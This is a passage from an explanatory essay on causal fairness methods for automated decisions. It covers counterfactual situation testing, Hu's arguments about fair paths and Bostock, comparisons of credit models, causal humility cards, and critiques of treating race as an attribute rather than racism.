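Leaving out the English speeches also affects the result. Zárate and colleagues found a preference for the Hispanic candidate in English. Leavitt estimates an effect among compliers of 0.14 in that version, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20. His estimates for both Spanish versions are indistinguishable from zero. In English, the name and label raised the share of respondents who thought the candidate was Hispanic by 86 percentage points, which implies a difference of about 0.12 between the two candidates' ratings. Weighting all three versions equally would give an all-else-equal effect of about 0.04. The −0.01 estimate therefore applies to candidates who campaign in Spanish,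 and a study of all candidates might find some preference for Hispanic candidates even with language held fixed.

### Comparing a complainant with her counterpart

Leavitt's effects are averages over decision-makers, but the mortgage applicant wanted to know about her own case. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023) presents a computer science method that lets associated traits change for one person at a time. The method builds on *situation testing*, a legal technique that compares a complainant with similar people inside and outside her group. A longer paper with the same title (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) extends the method to combinations of race and gender.

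In the standard automated version, which Thanh and colleagues published in 2011, an auditor takes a woman whom a bank has refused and finds the k women and the k men in the bank's records whose finances most resemble hers. If the bank refused more of the women than of the men, she may have suffered discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that this ignores how gender affected her finances in the first place. Their test keeps the group of women and changes the group of men:

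1. Use a structural causal model to work out the records she would have had as a man, by the same three steps as in counterfactual fairness.
2. Find the k women most similar to her and the k men most similar to this counterpart.
3. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's, and flag her case if the result is above a chosen threshold, which they set at zero.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

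They call the idea "fairness given the difference", a phrase they credit to Kohler-Hausmann. In their example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a bank balance of about $7,000 has a male counterpart with a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. Standard situation testing would compare her with men who earn about $35,000, while their version compares her with men who earn about $51,000.

The first test of the method used 5,000 simulated loan applications, 1,712 of them from women. The simulation lowers women's salaries and balances, and the bank then approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000, regardless of gender. It refuses 60.9% of the women and 39.2% of the men. If the women's finances are replaced with the model's estimates of what they would have been as men, the refusal rate for women falls to 38.7%.

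The second data set covers the 21,790 law students whose records Kusner and colleagues had used. Alvarez and Ruggieri invented an admissions rule for a top law school that uses test scores and college grades and admits about 2.3% of these students. The table gives the number of cases that each method flags when k is 15. The last column gives the counts when the complainant and her counterpart are included in their respective groups, so it is the one to compare with counterfactual fairness.

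| Complainants | Standard situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Counterfactual fairness | Counterfactual situation testing with the pair included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, loans | 55 | 288 | 376 | 420 |
| Non-white applicants, law school | 33 | 256 | 231 | 286 |
| Women, law school | 77 | 78 | 56 | 99 |
| Non-white women, flagged for both race and gender in separate tests | 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
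| Non-white women, tested as one category | 14 | 130 | 113 | 130 |

In the loan data, the new method flags 288 cases, including all 55 that the standard method flags. Most are statistically significant (272 of the 288 and 44 of the 55). The additional cases are mainly women with finances so weak that the bank also refuses men like them. In these cases, the bank refused on average 92% of the similar women, 99% of the men with similar finances and 5% of the men who resembled the counterpart. The two methods hardly differ for women applying to law school, presumably because gender has little effect on scores and grades in the fitted model.

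The rows for non-white women come from the 2025 extension by Alvarez and Ruggieri. They report that EU law recognises discrimination on several grounds only if each ground holds separately. Their method flags 8 women under that rule and 130 when it treats "non-white woman" as a single category. They take this as support for recognising intersectional discrimination, the kind Crenshaw described. But in their breakdown of the women flagged only by the combined test, average refusal rates differ widely in the separate test for race (93% and 23%) and barely in the one for gender (96% and 94%). This suggests a simpler explanation, that most of these women would probably have had a claim on grounds of race alone and are excluded because they must prove both grounds.

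All these counts depend on the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri built the penalty for women into the loan data, so the counts show that the method can find a disadvantage when the auditor already knows its size. With real applicants, experts and the people affected would have to supply the model, and they might not agree.

### How much counterfactual fairness already lets change

Counterfactual fairness also avoids the all-else-equal comparison, since it recomputes everything downstream of the protected attribute. Alvarez and Ruggieri make this point in reply to Hu, Kohler-Hausmann, Kasirzadeh and Smart, who they think overlook it. Their reply answers the complaint that such methods change race and leave a person's circumstances alone, but not the complaint that those circumstances are part of race, because the model still needs an arrow from the protected attribute to salary, which treats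 salary as an effect of the attribute rather than part of it.

Counterfactual situation testing adds a comparison with similar people to counterfactual fairness, and the two can disagree. In one of the loan cases, the bank approved the woman's application and would have approved her male counterpart's, so the decision satisfies counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual situation testing flags her case because, in the group of her and the 15 women most like her, the bank refused half, while it refused none of the corresponding men. Alvarez and Ruggieri see this as an advantage, since courts want evidence of a pattern. But the bank uses a fixed formula, and an auditor who has it can calculate exactly what would happen to this woman. The bank refused other women, whose finances were slightly weaker. The method's confidence interval likewise measures how much the neighbours' results vary, and gives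 little indication of whether the causal model is right.

The within-race effect differs from both in that it needs no arrow from race to the other traits. The weights q₁ and q₀ record that neighbourhoods differ between groups, and the analyst can remain neutral on whether race caused this, consists in it or merely goes along with it. That avoids the modularity problem, but it also removes a distinction that counterfactual fairness makes. In the test-score example, the 10-point gap between the groups' average predictions consisted of 4 direct points, 5 points through the test and 1 point due to age. The three approaches count different parts of it:

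- With the test score held equal, the difference is 4 points.
- Counterfactual fairness changes the score by as much as group membership affected it, and the difference is 9 points.
- With each group's own distribution of scores, the difference is 10 points, because the weights include the effect of age.

The within-race effect is therefore the same as the plain gap.

### Whether a within-race effect is only a disparity

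That coincidence supports the objection that an "effect" that lets every associated trait vary may just be a new name for a known disparity, such as Black arrestees facing charges more often than white ones, or one group getting lower predictions.

Leavitt answers that every effect in his family consists of contrasts for a fixed decision-maker, whereas a disparity compares the outcomes of different people. The two can differ. Suppose half the prosecutors in a city charge 60% of arrestees and the other half charge 40%, whatever the file contains. If 80% of Black arrestees' files and 20% of white arrestees' files go to the stricter prosecutors, the city charges 56% of Black arrestees and 44% of white arrestees. The disparity is 12 points, but the within-race effect is zero because no prosecutor would respond differently to a different file.

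This is a good answer for human decision-makers, and it fails for the systems that the fairness definitions were meant to assess. An automated lender applies one formula g to everyone. If v includes everything the formula uses besides race, and the weights match the people who actually applied, the within-race effect is:

Σ g(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ g(0, v) q₀(v)

The first sum is the approval rate of Black applicants, and the second is the approval rate of white applicants. With only one decision-maker, the effect equals the disparity between these rates, so a test requiring the effect to be zero would be demographic parity.

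Alvarez and Ruggieri report a similar result for their method. As k grows, the two comparison groups eventually include everyone in the records, and the average difference approaches the overall gap between women and men. At that point the test would flag either every woman or none. A small k keeps the test closer to the individual case, but the auditor has to decide how small k should be.

They also concede that, in a setting already known to be biased, testing for indirect discrimination "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". If gender lowers salaries and the bank considers salaries, the method will usually flag indirect discrimination. They reply that a flag is only the first piece of evidence in a legal case, and that the bank can still argue that it needs to know what applicants earn. That is reasonable for a court, but the flag mostly repeats a disadvantage that was already in the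 causal model.

Calling the within-race effect causal therefore doesn't establish that it is an effect of race. It is the effect of replacing one typical file with another, and in the arrest example it was 16.5 points even though no prosecutor paid attention to race. Someone who thinks neighbourhood and prior record are part of race can call this an effect of race, while someone with a thin account of race will say that prosecutors responded to neighbourhoods and records that happen to differ between the groups. Leavitt accepts this, since he describes the choice of effect as a claim about what a racial category is.

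He suggests that a study could report several effects side by side, so that readers can see how the finding depends on that claim. For the mortgage lender, whose formula does not use race, the all-else-equal effect would be zero and the within-race effect would be the entire gap in approval rates. A mixed effect with income held fixed would be the gap between Black and white applicants who earn the same. This is the relevant figure if income is a fair ground for refusing a loan and neighbourhood is not.

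## Whether the choice of fair paths can be kept apart from measurement

Holding income fixed gives the relevant figure for the mortgage lender only if income is a fair ground for refusing a loan. Path-specific fairness depends on the same kind of judgement, because an analyst has to decide which effects of race or gender are acceptable before she can remove the others. Supporters of these methods can treat the choice of paths and the measurement as separate tasks, using ethics or law for the first and a causal model for the second. Lily Hu doubts that the two can be separated so easily.

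### Which grade gap to correct

Hu explains her objection in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019). She credits path-specific methods with taking into account that race affects people's lives long before an employer reads their applications. In her example, Jamal's grades depend on how well he knows the material and on a school environment that is hostile to Black students. A path-specific analysis would keep the effect of his knowledge and remove the effect of the hostile environment. To do this, the analyst needs to know what grade average a white counterpart would have had.

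Hu's three Gregs have averages of 3.7, 3.82 and 3.9, against Jamal's 3.7. Suppose an employer calls back every student with an average of at least 3.85. The employer rejects Jamal and would have rejected the first two Gregs, but not the third, whose average reflects the gap between Black and white students at Jamal's school. The fairness verdict therefore depends on which gap the analyst uses. Hu adds that the analyst could also use the gap for the whole state or for high-school juniors only. All of these gaps come from real data, so Hu thinks that causal facts cannot determine which one the analyst should use.

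Each gap is a difference between two averages, which does not by itself establish an effect of race. White students at a mostly Black school may differ from other white students for reasons unrelated to how the school treats them. A careful study would try to adjust for those differences, but no study can settle whether Jamal's counterpart should attend the same school. That depends on whether an employer should correct for school segregation as well as for what happens inside a school.

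Hu also argues that path-specific methods get the order of reasoning backwards. Suppose an analyst labels some paths unfair, removes their effects and looks at the resulting decisions. If the decisions match the analyst's idea of a fair procedure, the labels seem right, but only tautologically, Hu says. If they don't match, the analyst changes the labels. Hu asks what the causal model has added. She would start from the outcomes that a racially just procedure should produce. One of her examples is Stuyvesant High School, an elite public school in New York that had admitted a single-digit number of Black students. She thinks people's views about the purpose of such schools, and about racial balance in them, settle whether Stuyvesant's admissions are fair.

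An analyst can adjust her path labels and her moral verdicts until they agree without arguing in a circle, as long as either can change. If she approves of a university's admission figures, she may change her mind when she learns that the university marks down women's applications. The figures alone might not reveal this, as the simplified version of the Berkeley case showed. Causal information can therefore change a moral verdict even though it cannot supply one. Hu's argument is more persuasive about whether a school system is just than about what one employer did to one applicant.

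### A man who is attracted to men

The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice about whom to compare an employee with in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where it held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates the federal ban on sex discrimination at work. To apply the Court's test of changing one thing at a time, a judge must decide what else about the employee stays the same when the employee's sex changes.

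Suppose an employer fires everyone who is attracted to their own sex:

| Employee | Attracted to | Attracted to own sex? | Employer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Yes | Fires him |
| Woman | Men | No | Keeps her |
| Woman | Women | Yes | Fires her |
| Man | Women | No | Keeps him |

If we change the first man's sex and keep his attraction to men, we get the woman in the second row, who keeps her job. In this comparison his sex made a difference, so the employer discriminated. If we instead keep his attraction to his own sex, we get the woman in the third row, whom the employer also fires, so in this comparison his sex made no difference. We can't keep both, because a woman attracted to men is not attracted to her own sex.

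Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020) quote the employees' side comparing a man and a woman before the Supreme Court. Each says that they married their partner Bill last weekend, and the employer fires the man but gives the woman a couple of days off to celebrate. The Court accepted a comparison of this kind, but Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the two employees also differ in sexual orientation.

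More data about the employer would not settle the disagreement. One analyst can model the decision using the employee's sex and the sex the employee is attracted to, with the employer firing people when the two match. Another can use sex and orientation, with the employer firing people who are attracted to the same sex. Both models give the correct decision for every employee in the table, but sex has a direct effect only in the first.

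Counterfactual fairness has the same problem, even though it lets attraction change along with sex. One set of equations could imply that a man attracted to men would also have been attracted to men as a woman, while another could imply that he would have been attracted to women. Both can match the numbers of gay men and lesbians in the population, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the firing was fair.

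Dembroff and colleagues think that comparisons like the one about Bill sometimes lead to the right answer, but they reject the reasoning behind them. Both sides in the case assumed that they could switch an employee's sex and keep the employee's situation the same. Kohler-Hausmann's definition of discrimination doesn't need this assumption. On her account, an employer who fires men for loving men could be discriminating because it enforces an expectation about whom men should love, and that expectation is part of what being a man means in that society. She would still need a moral theory to explain why enforcing the expectation is wrong.

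A fixed rule for choosing comparisons would make the moral theory unnecessary, but the obvious rules have awkward results. One rule keeps the particular person (such as Bill) or place the same. A lawyer on the employers' side pointed out that this rule would make separate workplace showers count as sex discrimination, because a man who breaks the rules by using the women's shower would be compared with a woman who uses the same shower and has done nothing wrong. The lawyer wanted to compare him with a woman who uses the men's shower, keeping the relation the same instead of the place. But a rule that always keeps the relation the same would clear an employer who fires anyone married to a person of another race. If a white employee's race were changed and his marriage stayed interracial, the employer would still fire him.

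Someone who thinks discrimination is a causal notion could accept the first rule and say that providing separate showers does treat people differently because of sex, but justifiably. Mossé and colleagues allow this because they treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for discrimination. The moral question then comes after the causal one. But she still needs a reason to prefer the first rule, and if her reason is that it catches employers who deserve to be caught, she has used a moral judgement to answer the causal question. She could instead count sex as a cause whenever any comparison shows a difference. That needs no moral judgement, but so many workplace rules would meet the condition that it would settle few cases.

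In *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025), Hu argues more generally that attempts to settle whether sex caused a decision end up begging the question, according to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work.

### Whether causal facts depend on values

In *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Hu argues that, for categories such as race and sex, what causes what depends partly on moral and political facts. This thesis is stronger than the uncontroversial claim that values affect which causes people choose to study. Her argument starts from a puzzle about how audit studies, which approximate controlled experiments, investigate the causal significance of race and sex.

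*Bostock* suggests one way such a thesis could be true. Suppose that "the employer fired him because of his sex" is true only if the employer would have kept the right counterpart, and that moral facts determine which counterpart is right. Moral facts then help to make the statement true, but only by determining which difference between the rows of the table counts as an effect of sex. They do not affect the employer's behaviour, since it fires the same two people in the table whatever morality requires.

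A more specific statement does not depend on moral facts in the same way. "The employer fires men who are attracted to men and keeps women who are attracted to men" is true whichever comparison is fair. *Bostock* therefore gives good reason to think that some causal claims about sex are incomplete until someone specifies a comparison, and that people use moral reasons to choose one. It is weaker evidence that the causal relations themselves depend on morality.

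Some philosophers support a normative view of causation with psychological experiments in which people were more likely to call something a cause if it broke a norm. If two neighbours both fail to water a garden, for example, we tend to blame the dead plants on the one who had promised to water it. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, examines two arguments from such judgements to a normative account of causation and concludes that they better support a non-normative one. This removes one possible source of support for Hu's thesis but does not refute it, because her argument starts from audit studies.

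### Choosing a comparison before measuring it

In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt distinguishes choosing an effect from measuring it. This suggests a reply to Hu, that values help to choose a comparison but need not affect its measurement. A researcher could test this on *Bostock* by sending employers randomly assigned applications that match the four rows of the table. From the average responses, she could calculate how the first row differs from the second and from the third. Her moral views might determine which difference she calls the effect of sex, but they would not change either number. She would also have to make an assumption about employers, rather than about justice, that their response to one application does not depend on which others they receive.

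Hu and Kohler-Hausmann stated the constructivist position before Leavitt's paper appeared, and it overlaps with his. They accept empirical tests of discrimination, and Leavitt agrees with them that the choice of contrast depends on what race is. But they think a researcher must also defend a theory of fair treatment before she can present her result as a finding of discrimination.

Hu argues in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* that views about race also affect the statistical work that follows. She describes a dispute among social scientists over whether police records can show the effect of race on officers' use of force. If officers stop Black people for things they ignore in white people, the recorded stops of the two groups are not comparable. Some researchers concluded that the usual methods give the wrong answer. Others replied that a second difference between the groups of stops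 might cancel out the first.

Suppose officers stop 100 white and 100 Black people for serious offences, and use force on 20 of the white people and 30 of the Black people. They also stop another 100 Black people for jaywalking, which they overlook when white people do it, and use force on 5 of them. The records then show force in 20% of stops of white people and 17.5% of stops of Black people, although officers used force more often against Black people in stops for serious offences. An analyst who knew the reason for each stop could correct for this. Hu asks whether the analyst could correct in the same way for an officer's recorded "sense of threat", which may itself depend on race.

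Hu also gives an example from sentencing, in which one expert compares Black and white defendants with the same history of parole violations, while another objects that race contributes to the violations. Hu regards many such arguments about statistical method as disagreements about race.

Leavitt's distinction handles the sentencing example fairly well. The first expert wants to measure how courts treat defendants with the same record, while the second wants to include the effect of race on the record, so they disagree about what to measure. The policing dispute is different because both sides want to measure the same thing. Whether officers overlook white jaywalkers is a fact about officers that someone could investigate by watching the streets. A researcher's politics may affect what she believes about this, but it does not change what officers do. Hu also treats such questions as more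 than political. She says that accounts of society can be more or less accurate, and that the evidence marginalised people put forward in social movements is a superior form of empirical evidence. That is a reason to consult them about which assumptions are plausible.

One limit of Leavitt's separation is that his method takes as given the researcher's choice of which facts about a person to include. That choice was the point in dispute in *Bostock*. If the list contains sex and the sex a person is attracted to, all four combinations exist. If it also contains same-sex attraction, only four of the eight combinations are possible, so a researcher cannot vary the three facts independently.

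The other limit is that a researcher who changes only a name cannot choose the contrast in advance, because it depends on what readers infer from the name, though those inferences can still be studied empirically. An analyst can measure a fully specified contrast without making value judgments, but needs them to conclude from the result that someone discriminated.

### Two models of the same loan applicants

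In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) tests how much a disagreement about one causal arrow can matter, using German records that classify 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. His first model has arrows from gender to financial status, loan size, loan length, and credit risk. His second model omits only the arrow from gender to credit risk.

He fits both models to 700 of the applicants and treats each as a simulated loan officer who decides on the other 300. Each officer approves anyone whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least 70%.

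| Result | Officer with the arrow | Officer without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Women's approval rate minus men's | −59.4 points | −17.0 points |
| Approvals if everyone were female, minus approvals if everyone were male | −45.0 points | +9.7 points |
| The same, keeping each applicant's inferred background factors | −15.0 points | +3.7 points |

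The officers reach different decisions on 65 of the 300 applicants, or 21.7%. They are about equally bad at telling good risks from bad ones. Given one good and one bad risk picked at random, the first officer ranks the good one higher 56.3% of the time and the second 55.5%, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either model.

The cutoff helps explain why one arrow matters so much. In the first model, being male multiplies the odds of being a good risk by about 1.5. The predictions lie in a narrow range, so a modest shift moves many applicants across the 70% cutoff. It is also hard to tell from the records whether gender has any direct effect. Álvarez tries another version of the model in which the effect is two standard errors smaller, and it almost disappears.

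Each simulated officer makes its own decisions, so the experiment does not quite show two observers reaching different findings about the same ones. The gaps of 59.4 and 17.0 points describe two sets of approvals, and anyone could calculate them without a causal model. The mortgage lender is a clearer example because two auditors can disagree about the same refusal. The applicant has 90 points, needs 100, and would gain 12 from living in a richer neighbourhood. Suppose both auditors agree that race affects nothing else in her score. If one thinks that race affected where she lives and the other thinks it did not, the first will conclude that she would have got the loan had she been white, and the second that the lender would still have refused.

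Álvarez is careful about what his results imply. The officers are computer models, and the gender variable comes from a column that mixes sex with marital status. He says that preferring the officer without the arrow is a moral judgement, which is not part of his method. He also treats causal models of human systems as competing worldviews, without assuming that one of them is true. That seems right for a dispute about which paths are fair, but less so for the arrow in his experiment, because better data could help show whether lenders' records understate women's reliability, or whether gender affects repayment at all.

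### What to claim when the diagram is uncertain

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ask what an organisation may claim about fairness when several causal diagrams remain plausible. They are concerned that a finding which depends on one diagram can lose its qualifications as it passes from analysts to auditors and managers. They propose four requirements:

1. Disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the finding.
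2. Let others challenge it with defensible alternative models.
3. Accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result.
4. Match the strength of the claim, and of any action based on it, to the evidence.

They apply three algorithms that try to infer causal arrows from patterns in data to a well-known data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. PC finds a direct arrow from sex to income and further paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also finds a direct arrow from sex, but no path from race. FCI leaves most arrows undecided, and the only complete path it finds from a protected attribute to income starts from marital status. No path from a protected attribute to income appears in all three diagrams.

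An auditor who used only GES might report that race does not affect income. Zanna and colleagues think she should report only that this algorithm found no path from race in these data. The data do not directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that race has no effect. Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three diagrams are equally plausible, and the example would be more informative if experts had first ruled out the implausible ones.

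They propose a document called a *Causal Card* to keep such qualifications attached to a finding. It states the claim, the models considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the claim holds under other plausible models. It also labels the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records what the organisation did in response. A card for the mortgage lender could state that race has no unfair effect on its formula's results if race did not influence where applicants live, or if the path through neighbourhood is fair. The applicant would then know which assumptions to challenge.

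Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether the cards change anyone's decisions, and they offer no general rule for choosing which alternative models to consider. They warn that organisations may exaggerate uncertainty to delay fixing a problem. They reply that uncertainty about serious discrimination can justify extra precaution, and that failing to prove a system unfair does not show that it is fair.

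Uncertainty about missing variables or the direction of an arrow is different from disagreement about whether a path is fair. Better evidence can reduce that uncertainty, but the label "unresolved" is less useful for moral disagreement. In *Bostock*, the judges could have known everything about the employer's behaviour and still disagreed about the right comparison. Waiting for more evidence would not have answered the legal question, and the employee would still have been without a job.

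## Whether these models can represent structural inequality

In the mortgage example, an analyst might report that race lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, 8 through her income and 12 through her neighbourhood. A historian could attribute the same 20 points to lenders who refused Black families loans in some neighbourhoods, governments that spent less on schools in the others, and employers who paid those schools' graduates less. The historian is describing *structural inequality*, which is disadvantage that a group suffers because of institutions, laws and accumulated conditions, not only individual decision-makers. Critics of causal fairness models say that the analyst wrongly attributes the effects of racism to race.

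### Race or racism

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, and that it is more accurate to describe race as a relation between groups, which institutions create and maintain. The paper mainly criticises criteria that compare statistics between groups, such as demographic parity, but its argument also applies to counterfactual fairness, where the protected attribute A is one entry in a person's record.

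Whether researchers attribute a disparity to race or to racism can affect policy. Suppose a study concludes that being Black raises the risk of asthma, and a health department responds by screening Black patients more often. If the study had traced the asthma to damp flats beside a motorway, the department might have repaired the flats instead. Hanna and colleagues want fairness researchers to follow those in public health, who have increasingly turned from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism.

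A 2022 workshop paper, *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?*, draws on disability studies to argue that different ways of imagining a fair world lead to different causal estimates. For example, a wheelchair user who cannot get to an upstairs office could get there if she were able to walk, or if the building had a lift. Both statements are true, but only the one about the lift suggests changing the building. Counterfactual fairness resembles the statement about walking, because it imagines changing the person.

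The workshop paper also mentions assimilation, in which racism pushes people to become more like the majority. For example, Jamal might apply for a job as Greg because he expects employers to ignore applicants named Jamal. If he had been white, he might have been named Greg anyway. If the employer would call him back in both cases, the decision satisfies counterfactual fairness, even though he had to hide his name to get the callback.

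Lily Hu's *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020) examines a 2018 report on policing by the US National Academies. The report acknowledges many studies of racial disparities but finds little quantitative evidence on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense". Hu observes that this causal question covers only what race adds to existing inequalities in housing, wealth and health, which researchers treat as background when they look for discrimination.

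Suppose a city's police stop 12% of Black residents and 4% of white residents each year. If neighbourhood accounts for 5 percentage points of the difference and officers' reports of suspicious behaviour account for the other 3, the direct effect of race is zero, even though police still stop Black residents three times as often. Hu argues that an analyst can reduce the direct effect to zero by adding mediators, without finding anything that makes the stops fair.

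The charge about race and racism contains three claims: that analysts change the wrong variable, leave out history and feedback, and use tests that count equal treatment as fair even in an unequal society. These claims need separate answers because a model can avoid one of these faults and still have the others.

### Changing a person or changing a city

When the analyst sets the mortgage applicant's race to white, only the applicant changes, and the city remains segregated. The white version of the applicant scores 110 because the model assigns her a higher income and a house in a richer neighbourhood. This doesn't show what she would have scored if the city had never been segregated. Her score might be higher than 90, but white residents' scores might also be different, and today's equations may not describe how either would be determined.

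In a complaint against one lender, changing one person's race in the model is a reasonable way to estimate how much disadvantage the lender's formula passed on to her. The same method works less well for describing a fairer city. For example, a city might have 1,000 white and 1,000 Black households, and two neighbourhoods of 1,000 homes each. If white households occupy 900 of the homes in the rich neighbourhood, a model fitted to the city's records gives a white household a 90% chance of living there. If an analyst then sets every household's race to white, the model places 1,800 households in that neighbourhood's 1,000 homes.

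A statistician could answer that the calculation averages 2,000 separate changes, each made while everyone else stays where they are. That answer is coherent, but the average does not describe a city that could exist. The calculation assumes *no interference*, which means that changing one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) argues that structural conditions often violate this assumption. For example, if one resident's income rises, so does the average income of her neighbourhood, which can affect her neighbours.

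### Race as a result

Fairness diagrams usually have arrows leading out of race and none leading into it. Hanna and colleagues cite research by the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner suggesting that racial classification is also a result of inequality. In surveys, people who move up in society may choose a lighter racial category, while people who lose their jobs or go to prison may choose a darker one. If a researcher uses race recorded after prison to explain who went to prison, she may mistake some of the effects of prison for effects of race.

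Researchers may know little about the variable they call race, as the Broward County data show. Nabi and Shpitser used these records to estimate a direct effect, and Plečko and Bareinboim used them to break a disparity into parts. The records classify defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who first analysed the data, how the county had assigned these labels, and he did not know. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that a person's recorded race can change between records, even within a single jurisdiction.

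Feedback can also run through the system that makes the predictions. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of offences, but the police send 60 of their 100 officers to the one where most Black residents live. Each officer records one offence, and a computer program then allocates next year's officers in proportion to recorded offences. With P for the number of officers in this neighbourhood and R for the number of offences they record:

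- R(this year) = P(this year)
- P(next year) = 100 × R(this year) / 100

The program sends 60 officers again, and will do so every year. Someone who looks at a single year of data might conclude that the neighbourhood has more crime. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey in which Rashida Richardson and others examined 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing. In nine of them, the systems used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

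The two equations are a causal model with a separate variable for each year. They show that the disparity comes from the original allocation of officers and that the program preserves it. An analyst could also use them to work out what would happen if the police started with 50 officers in each neighbourhood. Causal models can therefore represent feedback, although critics are right that a diagram of race, a few mediators and one decision omits it.

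### Equal treatment in an unequal city

The mortgage lender never uses race in its formula, so it passes any test that measures only direct effects. It also passes a path-specific test if the analyst treats the paths through income and neighbourhood as fair. An applicant who lives with the results of segregation may reasonably feel that these tests miss the problem. Hu makes a similar point about résumé studies, which she calls a "low bar" because an employer who passes one may still discriminate in other ways.

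This criticism does not apply equally to counterfactual fairness. If race lowered the applicant's score by 20 points through income and neighbourhood, a counterfactually fair lender has to add those points back, and she gets the loan. But suppose a white applicant grew up on the same street, went to the same school and also scores 90. If being Black would not have lowered his score any further, a lender that gives her 20 points need not give him any. This may be the right answer to a complaint about race, but it does not change the poor school that held both of them back.

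Hanna and colleagues also object that criteria for comparing groups treat every group as interchangeable and ignore which ones are higher in the social order. The formula for counterfactual fairness does this too, since swapping a and a′ leaves it unchanged. A lender that gave Black applicants 25 points to make up for the 20 they had lost would fail the test, and so would a lender that gave them 15. Whether the extra 5 points would be wrong depends on history and on a theory of justice, which the formula doesn't include.

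### Using effects of race to look for racism

In *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022), the philosophers Daniel Malinsky and Liam Kofi Bright argue that on many social constructionist views we can coherently suppose that a person's race was different, without treating race as biological. They also argue that the effects of race matter to policy only indirectly. An estimate of these effects can start an inquiry into the various mechanisms of racism, and a government can design policies to act on those mechanisms.

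On this view, an analyst who says that race lowered the mortgage applicant's score by 12 points through her neighbourhood has found an effect that still needs explaining. Lenders may have turned her parents down, estate agents may have shown them fewer houses, or the city may have spent less on the schools nearby. Each explanation suggests a different policy. This is a good answer to the complaint that the analyst has blamed race for racism, as long as somebody goes on to find the right explanation. A lender that adjusts its predictions to meet a fairness criterion can skip that step, because the adjustment is 12 points whichever explanation is correct.

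An inquiry that starts from the effects of race can also miss some kinds of racism. Suppose a town closes its public swimming pools because white officials do not want Black and white residents to swim together. Afterwards, no resident can use a public pool, so race has no effect on access. The pools still closed because of racism, and a researcher could discover this by reading the council's minutes or comparing the town with others that kept their pools open.

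*Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* suggests that estimating an effect of race makes more sense when race stands for the experience of discrimination or structural inequality. It also notes that some researchers find the meaning of discrimination ambiguous. Where good data exist, researchers would do better to measure those experiences directly than to use race as a proxy, since people of the same race may have had very different ones.

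### Equalising incomes in a model

In *On causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) interpret racial disparities without supposing that anyone's race changes. They ask how much of a disparity would remain if the racial groups had the same socioeconomic circumstances.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the risk of some disease depends on race and on family income in childhood:

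| Childhood income | Risk for Black adults | Risk for white adults | Share of Black adults | Share of white adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Overall, 27% of Black adults and 14.5% of white adults get the disease, a gap of 12.5 points. If Black families had had the same income distribution as white families, the rate for Black adults would have been 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 20% = 23%. The gap would then be 8.5 points, so equalising childhood incomes would remove 4 of the 12.5 points.

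This calculation changes people's incomes but not their race, so it avoids Holland's objection. It assumes that income causes the difference in risk between the two rows. If poor families got ill because they lived near a polluting factory, giving them more money might not help unless they moved away. It also assumes that the risk in each row would stay the same after incomes changed.

VanderWeele and Robinson explain in their rejoinder that the interpretation depends on whether the analyst adjusts for socioeconomic status early or late in life. Higher family incomes in childhood could also improve people's education and adult incomes, and these improvements would count as part of the effect. A change in adult income would come too late to affect childhood. In the working-paper version of their article, they also discuss a stronger reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect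 of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. This reading requires all four to be hypothetically changeable, and VanderWeele and Robinson acknowledge that it faces difficulties.

Hu shares Kohler-Hausmann's doubt that race would have the same effects in a society with equal incomes, and asks whether Blackness itself would be the same there. She also rejects dividing a disparity into parts due to race and to class, because she thinks material subordination is part of what makes racial categories what they are.

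If Black families had the income distribution of white families, doctors' expectations and the location of clinics might change, and the risks in the table would change with them. The figures could still be a reasonable guide to the effects of a programme that raises the incomes of a few hundred families. Hu is also right that the remaining 8.5 points should not count as the effect of "race itself", since they could come from inherited wealth, neighbourhoods, medical treatment or anything other than childhood income.

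### Adding neighbourhoods and policies

A calculation that equalises incomes does not tell a government how to do it. To compare actual policies, an analyst can add variables for neighbourhoods, institutions or laws, as Mhasawade and Chunara (2021) do in their work on multi-level models. Suppose person i lives in neighbourhood j, and that I is her childhood income and C is 1 if the neighbourhood has a free clinic and 0 if it does not. Her health could follow the equation:

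Yᵢ = g(Aᵢ, Iᵢ, Cⱼ, Uᵢ)

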